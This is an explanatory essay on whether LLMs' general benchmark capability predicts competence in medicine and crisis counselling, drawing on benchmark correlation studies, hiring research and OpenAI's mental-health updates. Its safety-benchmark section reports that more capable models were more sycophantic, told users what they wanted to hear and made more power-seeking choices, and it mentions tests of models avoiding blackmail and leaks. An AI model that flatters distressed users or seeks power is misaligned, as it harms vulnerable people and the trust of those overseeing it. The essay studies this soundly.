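# Does General AI Capability Predict Competence in Medicine and Counselling?

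## What the inference claims and when it would hold

Large language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and hold conversations. The same model may help one person with a tax return and another with a panic attack. Nobody can test a model on everything people will ask of it, so developers and buyers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. General capability is what a model's scores on many different benchmarks have in common, and testers usually summarise it in one index. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

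Many people infer that a model ranked high on such an index will also do well at work the index does not cover. Suppose a university sets up a night-time chat service for students in distress and uses the leading model on the Intelligence Index, a public ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as an equally weighted average of four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and "general". Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists the nine tests behind the index, one of which sets models long business assignments. None of the four categories is conversation with a frightened person. The company also has a healthcare index, but it gives the components as clinical knowledge, clinical reasoning, multi-step work with software and the avoidance of made-up facts.

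According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI made a related choice in September 2025, when it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Its stated reason was narrower than the university's. OpenAI said the reasoning model applies its safety guidelines more consistently. This claim is about the behaviour at issue, and OpenAI could test it directly, whereas the university has only the ranking as evidence.

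The students need the model to have domain competence, which means doing the real work of a field to the standard its practitioners accept, including in rare and difficult cases. Counselling is a high-stakes domain because a single bad answer can cause serious harm. It also consists largely of sensitive interpersonal tasks, which succeed or fail depending on how someone understands, answers and guides a vulnerable person.

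### The four steps

Spelled out, the university's reasoning runs like this:

1. High scores on many tests reflect a shared ability, and not just familiarity with the tests or a heap of separate skills.
2. Answering people in distress draws on that ability.
3. The model uses the ability by default, when nobody has told it what a good answer looks like.
4. Nothing particular to live work with people breaks the link, whether long conversations, poor information or rare cases.

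The inference holds only if all four steps do. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure of all four. If a step fails, a model may still be good with distressed people, for instance because its developer trained it for that work, but the ranking would not be the reason to believe so.

The conclusion can also mean either that the top model will handle a task better than the others or that it will handle the task well enough to meet some standard. No correlation can establish that a model meets a standard. Even if the index ranked models perfectly by counselling skill, the best of them might still fall short of what a counselling service would accept from a trainee.

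### Whether the scores reflect an ability that carries over

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of the subject. Construct validity becomes an issue when someone reads a score as a measure of an underlying quality. Some uses of a test need no theory of what it measures. For example, an employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict something the employer does care about.

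Their worked example concerns an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 one measure does not help predict the other.) That figure and a description of the study are enough to support using X to predict sweaty palms. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imaginary findings. X correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Anxious people should strike their friends as tense, and ambition should go along with vocational aims, so the findings together favour anxiety, though no single correlation could have settled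 the question.

They also explain why practitioners need constructs. A counsellor usually has to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has computed a correlation. The university is in the same position, because it has no data on how index scores relate to the quality of replies to students at two in the morning. It relies instead on a construct, something like "intelligence". To defend that, it would need evidence that index scores rise with experts' grades of real conversations, and that they do so for the right reason.

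A high score may reflect something other than capability. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that researchers report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Test questions may have appeared in the training data, annotators mislabel answers, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift scores drastically. The dominant statistical factor behind the scores in Kearns's data looked like a proxy for model size, but larger models may also be more capable. The thesis also derives capability estimates that predict results on benchmarks not used to fit them, which supports the first step. These results don't establish the second step, which needs evidence from conversations.

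Researchers could check competence directly, without the ranking, by grading models' replies to distressed people. They often grade with a rubric, a list of specific criteria, usually weighted, such as whether the reply asks about immediate danger. Because expert time is expensive, many use an automated judge, a language model that applies the rubric to another model's replies. These grades need validating too. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as "rigid" partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. They doubt that straightening the blotter is a better sample of rigidity than the drawing test the rating is supposed to validate. Similarly, an automated judge that rewards warm wording would pass a warm reply that overlooks a suicide plan. If the tested model learned from text similar to the judge's, it might well write such replies, and its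 test results would agree with the judge's grades even if the replies helped no one.

### Ability and default behaviour

Most benchmark questions make clear what counts as an answer, but a student's message that nothing matters any more does not. The student may want information or company, or may want someone to notice. A model that writes an excellent reply after an expert has described one may write something quite different without that description. The student gets the model's default behaviour, which is what it does when nobody tells it what they want.

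Occupational psychologists similarly distinguish maximum from typical performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the distinction with US Army research from the 1980s, in which soldiers repaired a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off the steps. Most people do their best when observed for a short time. Average work over months depends on effort as well as knowledge, so Sackett and colleagues expect mental ability to predict it less well than it predicts performance under observation. The parallel is loose, because a model's default behaviour depends on its training and instructions rather than on effort. Even so, a test that elicits a model's best performance is a poor guide to its ordinary replies.

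OpenAI's own figures show how much a model's default behavior can change. In October 2025, the company announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had updated ChatGPT's default model with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts about psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. These were test prompts judged by OpenAI's own rules, so 27% is not the rate in everyday use. The new training may have taught the model something or led it to use an ability it already had. Either way, the general capability of a model with hundreds of millions of users had not been enough to make it follow these rules reliably, and work aimed at this kind of reply improved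 the results.

### Long conversations, rare cases and averages

If 98% of a model's replies are adequate and the inadequate ones occur independently, a conversation of fifty replies has a 36% chance of containing no inadequate reply. In practice, inadequate replies are not independent, and they may become more common as a conversation goes on. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards "so they remain reliable in long conversations". It also admitted that the classifier meant to trigger blocks sometimes rated messages as less severe than they were.

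An average taken over whole conversations can mislead even more, because it ignores which conversations go badly. Suppose 1,500 of a million conversations involve a person who is planning suicide. Model A handles 98% of the million adequately, and its 20,000 failures are all long-winded answers to students worried about deadlines. Model B handles 99% adequately, but its 10,000 failures include 750 of the 1,500 conversations with people planning suicide. B has the higher average, but no counselling service that saw this breakdown would choose it.

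The rate in this example is plausible. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include one or two such people on average, and more than one sample in five would include none. Testers can avoid this problem by deliberately collecting the rare cases and reporting them separately, but a general index does not do this.

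### What general ability predicts in people

The university's inference feels natural because people make it about one another. They expect someone with top marks in every subject to do well in medical school, and a doctor who knows a great deal to be a safe doctor. Psychologists and medical educators have tested this and found it somewhat true.

General mental ability, the human counterpart of the index, is what a person's results on varied mental tests have in common. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated its correlation with overall job performance at .51, and for decades it was widely considered the best predictor of performance. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found an error in how researchers had adjusted such figures. If an employer hires only high scorers, performance records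 exist only for them, and the narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to compensate, but they had based the size of the adjustment on studies of job applicants and applied it to all studies. About 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, where the range was usually not much narrower than normal. Removing the excess adjustment lowered the estimate to .31.

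*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowers the estimate again, to .22, using studies from this century. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the successive estimates correspond to about 26%, 10% and 5%. However, *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the older corrections and denies that the true figure is much lower. One suggested reason for the fall since the last century bears directly on counselling. Sackett and colleagues repeat the suggestion, from an earlier report of the new data, that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so "performance" includes more dealings with other people, for which mental ability matters less.

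In the same review, tests built around the particular job predicted job performance better than general ability did. Structured interviews averaged .42 and job knowledge tests .40. Results varied widely, though, and for structured interviews the middle 80% of settings ranged from .18 to .66. General ability is still the best available predictor of how well people learn during long and expensive training.

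In medicine, doctors with higher licensing-exam scores have slightly lower patient mortality. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) covered 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure in Pennsylvania, under 2,525 doctors who had trained abroad. A score about 20 points higher (one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) went with a 4% lower risk of death. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025), a study from within the organisation that holds the exam data, covered 150,907 patients and found 6% lower odds of death per standard deviation. About 2.7% of those patients died, so the difference is roughly 27 deaths per thousand against 25. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences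 between hospitals for 12%. Neither study could assign patients to doctors at random, but a difference of two deaths per thousand is important, and it is evidence that written knowledge tests measure something that matters in patient care.

Doctors' work can also be judged by patient complaints. The main study of these, *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007), followed 3,424 doctors licensed in Ontario or Quebec for up to their first twelve years of practice. The doctors had taken an exam in which trained observers watched them deal with people playing patients. Some scenes tested communication, such as talking with a terminally ill patient who refuses treatment. Regulators upheld 696 complaints, and doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication had 38% more upheld complaints.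 The written exam barely predicted the communication score. The correlation was .10 for the multiple-choice part and .14 for the whole exam, or .23 after a correction for the unreliability of both measures. The corrected figure is fairer because the communication test used only three or four scenes, but it is still low.

Yet one part of the written exam predicted complaints at least as well as the communication score did. It set short clinical problems and asked only about decisions where doctors tend to make mistakes and where a mistake could harm the patient. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on this part had 51% more upheld complaints, compared with 25% more for the multiple-choice part. Adding the communication score improved the prediction further. So a written test can predict complaints if it focuses on these decisions, but it will still miss some of what goes wrong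 between doctor and patient. In Britain, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* also linked weak results in two postgraduate exams to later sanctions.

The evidence for counselling is thinner. In *Therapist Effects*, Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009) showed 25 therapists at a university counselling centre eight short videos of actors playing difficult clients, one of them angry and sure that therapy could not help. The therapists responded aloud on the spot, and two clinicians rated their responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy and persuasiveness. Across records for 1,141 clients, those of higher-rated therapists improved faster (r = .47). Neither the therapists' own descriptions of their social skills nor their school of therapy predicted improvement. The main analysis left out one therapist with unusually poor results, and with only 24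 therapists, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .7. Most of the client data also came from before the test. With those reservations, performance on a sample of counselling under difficult conditions predicted good counselling.

### What the human inference takes for granted

Exams for doctors can safely leave out many abilities that practically every adult has, such as recognizing that a person in tears is upset. When a high score predicts good care, the prediction depends on these assumed abilities as well as the tested ones. A benchmark designed the same way leaves out the same abilities, but we can't assume that a model has them.

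The exam presupposes supervised practice. Doctors who sit the Canadian clinical exam have already spent at least a year in postgraduate training, and more follows. A model may go from being ranked to talking with users without anything comparable. It is less clear how much supervised practice matters in counselling. *Therapist facilitative interpersonal skills and training status* reports a randomised trial in which 23 therapists, chosen for high or low interpersonal skill and for whether they had training, each saw two students for seven sessions. The therapists' interpersonal skill made a difference, with a negligible effect from training. The trial was small and its clients were undergraduates found through screening, so it does not prove that counsellors need no supervision. But it suggests that much of what helps a client comes from ordinary human experience acquired long before any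 course in therapy.

A person who can explain how two drugs interact will almost certainly hear something ominous in "I've given the cat away". People tend to have both abilities because they grow up among others with fears and bodies much like their own. That experience is what a model most obviously lacks. It learns from text instead, and may have one ability without the other, an uneven profile that researchers describe as "jagged". Kearns therefore warns against starting from the assumption that a model's behaviour will match human intuitions. Text does contain a vast amount about grief, shame and fear, and a model may have learned most of what it needs from it. Showing this requires evidence about models, because correlations between abilities in humans can't establish it.

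Models also differ from a profession because every conversation with a model uses a copy of the same system. The 1,744 doctors in the Pennsylvania data each had different blind spots, and a colleague may catch what one of them misses. A popular model has the same blind spots in every conversation. However, a developer can update every copy at once, so it can correct a fault faster than a medical school could retrain all its graduates, as OpenAI's update of its default model suggests.

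The inference is helped by the fact that models vary more in ability than licensed doctors do. Licensed doctors have all met the same requirements, and within such a narrow range even a strong underlying link will look weak. Models range from small ones that can barely hold a conversation to frontier systems, so general capability could easily predict counselling quality better across models than exam scores predict anything across doctors. But the university is choosing among the leading models, and the gap between them is shrinking, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A link that holds across the full range may be of little use for choosing between first place and third.

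## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

The university's reasoning starts from the idea that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Researchers check this with a rank correlation, which measures how closely the models' order on one test matches their order on another. Suppose five models come first to fifth on a coding test, and the same five come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a mathematics test. Four of them have moved by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Ranks suit benchmarks better than raw scores because the last few points on a nearly solved test may take as much progress as a twenty-point gain in the middle of the scale.

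Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations for every pair among 17 benchmarks, with at least five models tested on both benchmarks in each pair. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or "other") and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The 0.68 matters more to the university, which wants to use results in coding and science to predict competence in medicine and counselling. It is only 0.11 lower than the figure for benchmarks in the same category, a much smaller drop than would be expected if a test's subject were decisive.

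### A single dimension behind the scores

Principal component analysis condenses the 136 pairwise correlations among seventeen benchmarks. The analyst rescales the scores so that every benchmark has the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, called the first component. If its weights are all positive and similar, it is close to a plain average, and a model that scores high on it does well on most of the benchmarks. The analyst then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

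*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks from the July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the company whose index the university consulted. The analysis covered the 96 frontier model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. The mean rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. When k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the total variance, which is 8% for twelve unrelated benchmarks and 81% for twelve that correlate at 0.79.

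A dominant component is a good reason to summarise many benchmarks in one number. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index does this for 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, so the method estimates the relative difficulty of two benchmarks from the models tested on both. A model then gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on the same scale, even when the models are years apart and the older benchmarks have become too easy. The domain-specific versions of the index cover software engineering and mathematics.

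Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for it in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, whereas tests of human abilities usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. They then used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. They found a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores across the tests, compared with 40% to 50% in people. One of the twelve tests combined questions on clinical knowledge, medical genetics, ageing and sexuality, and models' scores on it correlated at 0.95 with their scores on US history.

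These correlations are strong partly because of the tests themselves. Chance has less effect on scores in a test with thousands of questions, which raises its correlation with other tests. Ilić and Gignac found a mean correlation of 0.63 among their six shortest tests, which had 52 questions or fewer. Their tests were also more alike than those in a human test battery, which would normally include spatial puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and likewise treats this result partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

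Still, a general index can predict results on tests that did not go into it. Zhu took twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, left out each of those four in turn, and predicted models' scores on it from their average on the other eleven. The averages accounted for 77% of the variance in the left-out scores, and using several factors instead of one average raised this only to 81%. Including the other three work benchmarks in each average made the prediction a little easier. One of the four, GDPval, consists of tasks from professional occupations, and another, τ²-Bench, has the model deal with a simulated customer, but none of the twelve benchmarks resembles counselling.

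### One deep ability or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses an earlier version of the index data, with 39 benchmarks, and finds that the first principal component accounts for about half the variance in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Only one other component is larger than would be expected from random numbers, and only slightly. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works through office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video, vision and very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

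Epoch AI offers two readings of the main component. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. On the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers fund work on each. Phones are an example of the contingent kind. Camera and battery quality correlate strongly across ten years of phones because newer phones have better versions of both, but a manufacturer that improves the camera still has to improve the battery separately.

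Benchmark scores look much the same under the deep and contingent readings. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer work and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports that reading, although training on such data might itself improve other abilities. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers had not trained for. If models' scores on it still followed the general component, that would support the deep reading. But such a benchmark is hard to identify, because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on.

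If the deep reading is right, a developer who makes a model better at coding also makes it better at answering the student who writes at two in the morning. If the contingent reading is right, the model will answer the student well only if its developer worked on that ability, and the index is informative only to the extent that developers who invest in coding and science also invest in conversations about distress. OpenAI's work with mental health experts on ChatGPT's default replies fits either reading. It may also be that some abilities are closely tied together and others are not.

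### Model size and release date

Kearns tested the objection that the dominant factor is a proxy for model size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Across 19 tasks on a public leaderboard of open models, the dominant factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks had in common, and size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474). To control for size, Kearns fitted a curve predicting each task's score from the parameter count and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64 before this adjustment and 0.48 after it.

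So the objection is only partly right. Among models of equal size, those that did well on one task still tended to do well on others. Greater size may also bring real capability. The objection applies when someone treats the factor as proof of a human-like general intelligence, or when the models being compared are all very large.

Developers rarely publish the size of frontier models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505). *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which covers 757 models, reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted, the leading factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of about 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.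 When Zhu counted each model only once, whatever its reasoning settings, the drop was 24 points.

Newer models really are usually better, so the university can reasonably expect this year's leader to answer students better than a model from three years ago. But it is choosing among models on sale in the same month, and the progress they share does not distinguish them. Zhu therefore recommends that buyers compare models within one release window.

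The general dimension may also have weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran a separate principal component analysis for each period of model development, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to confirm a change.

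### Subjects that follow the common factor and subjects that depart from it

A strong general factor can still predict performance in a particular subject poorly. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects. They estimated each model's overall ability and its ability in each subject, then compared the rankings.

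The rankings for professional psychology and clinical knowledge were practically identical to the overall ranking, each with a rank correlation of 1.00. Professional medicine had a correlation of 0.99. College mathematics had the lowest correlation, at 0.44, followed by global facts at 0.70 and abstract algebra and machine learning, both at 0.85. Moral scenarios, in which a model judges whether characters in short stories have done something clearly wrong, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but only two subjects were further from the common factor on the method's measure of discrepancy. Each question combines two stories, which is an unusual format, so the discrepancy does not necessarily mean that moral judgement is a separate ability.

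Psychology was the most typical subject, but this is limited evidence that an index can predict counselling skill, because knowing the professional psychology syllabus is a small part of talking to a frightened person. The method pulls each subject's estimate towards the common factor unless the answers provide evidence against this, so psychology's 1.00 means that Xie and colleagues detected no departure. Without this pull, the median correlation between subjects was still very high at 0.92, with a range of 0.49 to 0.99. About 98% of the models were community-made variants of a few originals, and variants of the same original are likely to share strengths and weaknesses.

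Models' scores across medical specialties also correlate when the models have to write out their answers. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which uses automated rubric grading, reports correlations above 0.9 among cardiology, infectious disease, haematology, and lung and intensive care medicine. Pathology and radiation oncology correlated less strongly with the other specialties. The correlation between specialties therefore does not depend wholly on the multiple-choice format, though a specialised field can be an exception.

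### Knowing what is right and doing it

Counselling depends on how a model behaves as well as on what it knows, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They defined capability as the first principal component of scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which explained about 71% of the variance among chat models, and computed its rank correlation with each safety measure. A higher score meant a safer model on every measure except the two preference measures, where it meant that judges liked the replies more.

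| Measure | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in short conversations, judged by a model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous replies | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
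| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The measures of moral knowledge and factual accuracy behave like ordinary capability benchmarks. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.68 with one another. Users also preferred the replies of more capable models, and *The Price of Intelligence* similarly reports a correlation of 0.70 between capability and users' votes for 69 models. These results support the inference from general capability to competence insofar as competence means knowing what is right and writing replies people like.

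But the more capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they more readily told users what they wanted to hear. This is a serious fault in a counsellor, because a student who writes that everyone would be better off without her needs someone who will gently disagree. A service that chose its model by capability, or even by users' votes, could have ended up with a more sycophantic one. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on knowledge benchmarks tend to rise with capability while scores on benchmarks of behavioural tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. The models they tested are also old, and developers can train against sycophancy, so the correlation of −0.67 may not hold today.

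In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar split. They measured general knowledge with two exam-style benchmarks. In models from 2024 and 2025, knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at simulated customer service. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 for 21 models, though they treat this comparison as exploratory.

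Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour as harmless had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing to carry out harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A small sample also limits *FDARxBench* (2026), in which scores on a test of reasoning about drug regulation correlate at −0.41 with scores on medical exam questions. This could be an exception to the general pattern, but it isn't statistically significant, because with only ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.63.

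### From medical benchmarks to clinical tasks

All the correlations so far relate one benchmark to another. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) examines how well benchmarks predict the results when medical researchers evaluate models for clinical use. Kim and Yoon found 168 studies published between January 2023 and January 2025 that compared at least three models, and extracted 702 evaluations of 85 models on 195 tasks. They then collected the models' benchmark scores and estimated the missing ones (about 42% for medical benchmarks) from the scores they had.

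MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on US medical licensing exams, was the best predictor of clinical performance, with a rank correlation of 0.588. Medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another (0.79 on average) and with general benchmarks (0.73).

Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The five models in the coding and mathematics example form ten pairs. The two rankings agree on eight and disagree on two, so tau is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For MedQA and clinical performance, tau was 0.52. If there are no ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in (1 + 0.52)/2 = 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

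Benchmarks with no medical content predicted clinical performance almost as well as medical exams did. GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. These correlations are some of the strongest evidence that general capability predicts medical competence. Models with extra training on medical text were also not substantially better than general models of similar size.

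However, calling these evaluations "clinical" overstates how closely they resemble work with patients. Multiple-choice questions made up 66% of them, and experts graded only the other 34%. Board exams and quizzes supplied 39% of the material. The correlation with MedQA was 0.76 for board exam questions but 0.54 for written patient cases, unsurprisingly, since MedQA is also a medical exam. The scoring method made little difference, with a correlation of 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks graded by people.

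The kind of task made more difference:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management, including long-term care | 14 | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 13 | 0.28 |

Answering patients has one of the weaker correlations with exam scores, at 0.52, but extracting information has a much weaker one and involves no contact with patients. The results therefore don't show that exams are worst at predicting how well models deal with people. The seven tasks in the answering-patients category mostly involve common questions and plain explanations of a condition, which depend heavily on knowledge. This may help explain why the correlation is so much higher than the 0.14 between Canadian doctors' written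 exam scores and their skill in communicating with patients, although models also vary more in ability than licensed doctors do. None of the seven tasks tests how a model responds to a patient who conceals how bad things are.

Differences between the categories are also uncertain. The average task compared only 3.6 models, and with three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. An average of seven such numbers could easily have been quite different. Random error in the clinical scores tends to pull the averages towards zero, so the underlying link between MedQA and clinical performance may be stronger than 0.588. The models are also old, and reasoning models had appeared too recently to be included. More than half of the evaluations were of OpenAI's GPT family.

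### Choosing among the leading models

The variety of the models affects these correlations more than their age does. Kim and Yoon's 85 models ranged from small open ones, some of which could barely follow a medical question, to GPT-4o. Epoch AI points out that correlations rise when the models on a benchmark span many years. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When benchmarks cover only recent models, the rankings can differ from one benchmark to another.

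This is range restriction, the effect that led hiring researchers to adjust their correlations upwards, and sometimes too far. The university has the reverse problem. It knows a correlation from a wide range of models and needs the one for its shortlist. Suppose that index scores and counselling quality both have a standard deviation of 1 across all models, and correlate at r. A model's expected counselling quality is then r times its index score, and everything the index misses adds scatter with a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only models whose index scores have a standard deviation of u. The part of counselling quality that the index predicts shrinks to a variance of r²u², while the scatter stays as it was. The correlation among the remaining models is therefore

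r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.6, roughly Kim and Yoon's figure, and a shortlist with 40% of the original spread (u = 0.4), the correlation within the shortlist is 0.24/√0.6976, or about 0.29. The index therefore accounts for 36% of the variance in quality across all models (0.6²), but about 8% on the shortlist (0.29²).

The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the scatter is as large at the top as elsewhere, but either assumption could be wrong. If the leading models have nearly perfect scores on a benchmark, it will separate them even less well than the formula implies. However, frontier models have scores on more benchmarks than obscure models do, and *The Price of Intelligence* reports that capability estimates are about twice as precise in the top fifth of models as in the bottom fifth. This makes the index more reliable for the top models, although precise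 capability scores don't reduce differences between models that come from their developers' choices about tone, caution or training for mental health.

Published rankings often don't clearly separate the leading models. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) estimates three abilities from a public leaderboard and gives a range of plausible ranks for the top five models on each. Every range includes first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions. Scores on mental health questions were also close in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), where eight frontier models scored between 0.568 and 0.627. Kimi K2.6 came first, and the newer Kimi K3 came last.

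The index is thus more useful to the university when the gap between two models is larger. Suppose again that r = 0.6, and that the scatter follows a bell curve and is independent for each model. A model that leads another by two standard deviations of the full range then has about an 86% chance of being the better counsellor. With a lead of one standard deviation, the chance is 70%. With a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is closer to the gap between neighbours at the top of a leaderboard, it is 52%.

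## Uneven performance across tasks and how well people predict it

Correlations between benchmarks describe differences between models. But a student who writes to the university's chat service uses a single model and is affected by how its performance varies from task to task. Strong correlations give very little information about that variation. The scores below are invented, and the last column gives the average for people who do each task professionally.

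| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | 35 | 55 | 75 | 95 | 80 |
| Medical exam questions | 40 | 58 | 77 | 96 | 80 |
| Summarising a meeting | 30 | 44 | 57 | 70 | 85 |
| Noticing a veiled mention of suicide | 15 | 22 | 31 | 40 | 85 |

The four models rank in the same order on every task, so the rank correlation between any two tasks is 1. The correlation between the scores themselves is above 0.99 for every pair. An index built from the first two rows would perfectly predict the order in the fourth. Yet model D, the best at every task, gets 96% on the exam and misses 60% of the veiled mentions of suicide. Calculating a correlation subtracts each task's average, which removes any information about whether models in general are good at the task.

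The gap between a model's best and worst tasks also grows, from 25 points for A to 56 for D, so general progress has made these models more uneven, though it has also improved their results on the weakest task.

### The consultants' experiment

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, credits the term "jagged" for profiles like D's to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023). That experiment randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it.

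Some of the consultants did 18 product-development tasks that the researchers judged to be within GPT-4's abilities. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. Other consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had selected as beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

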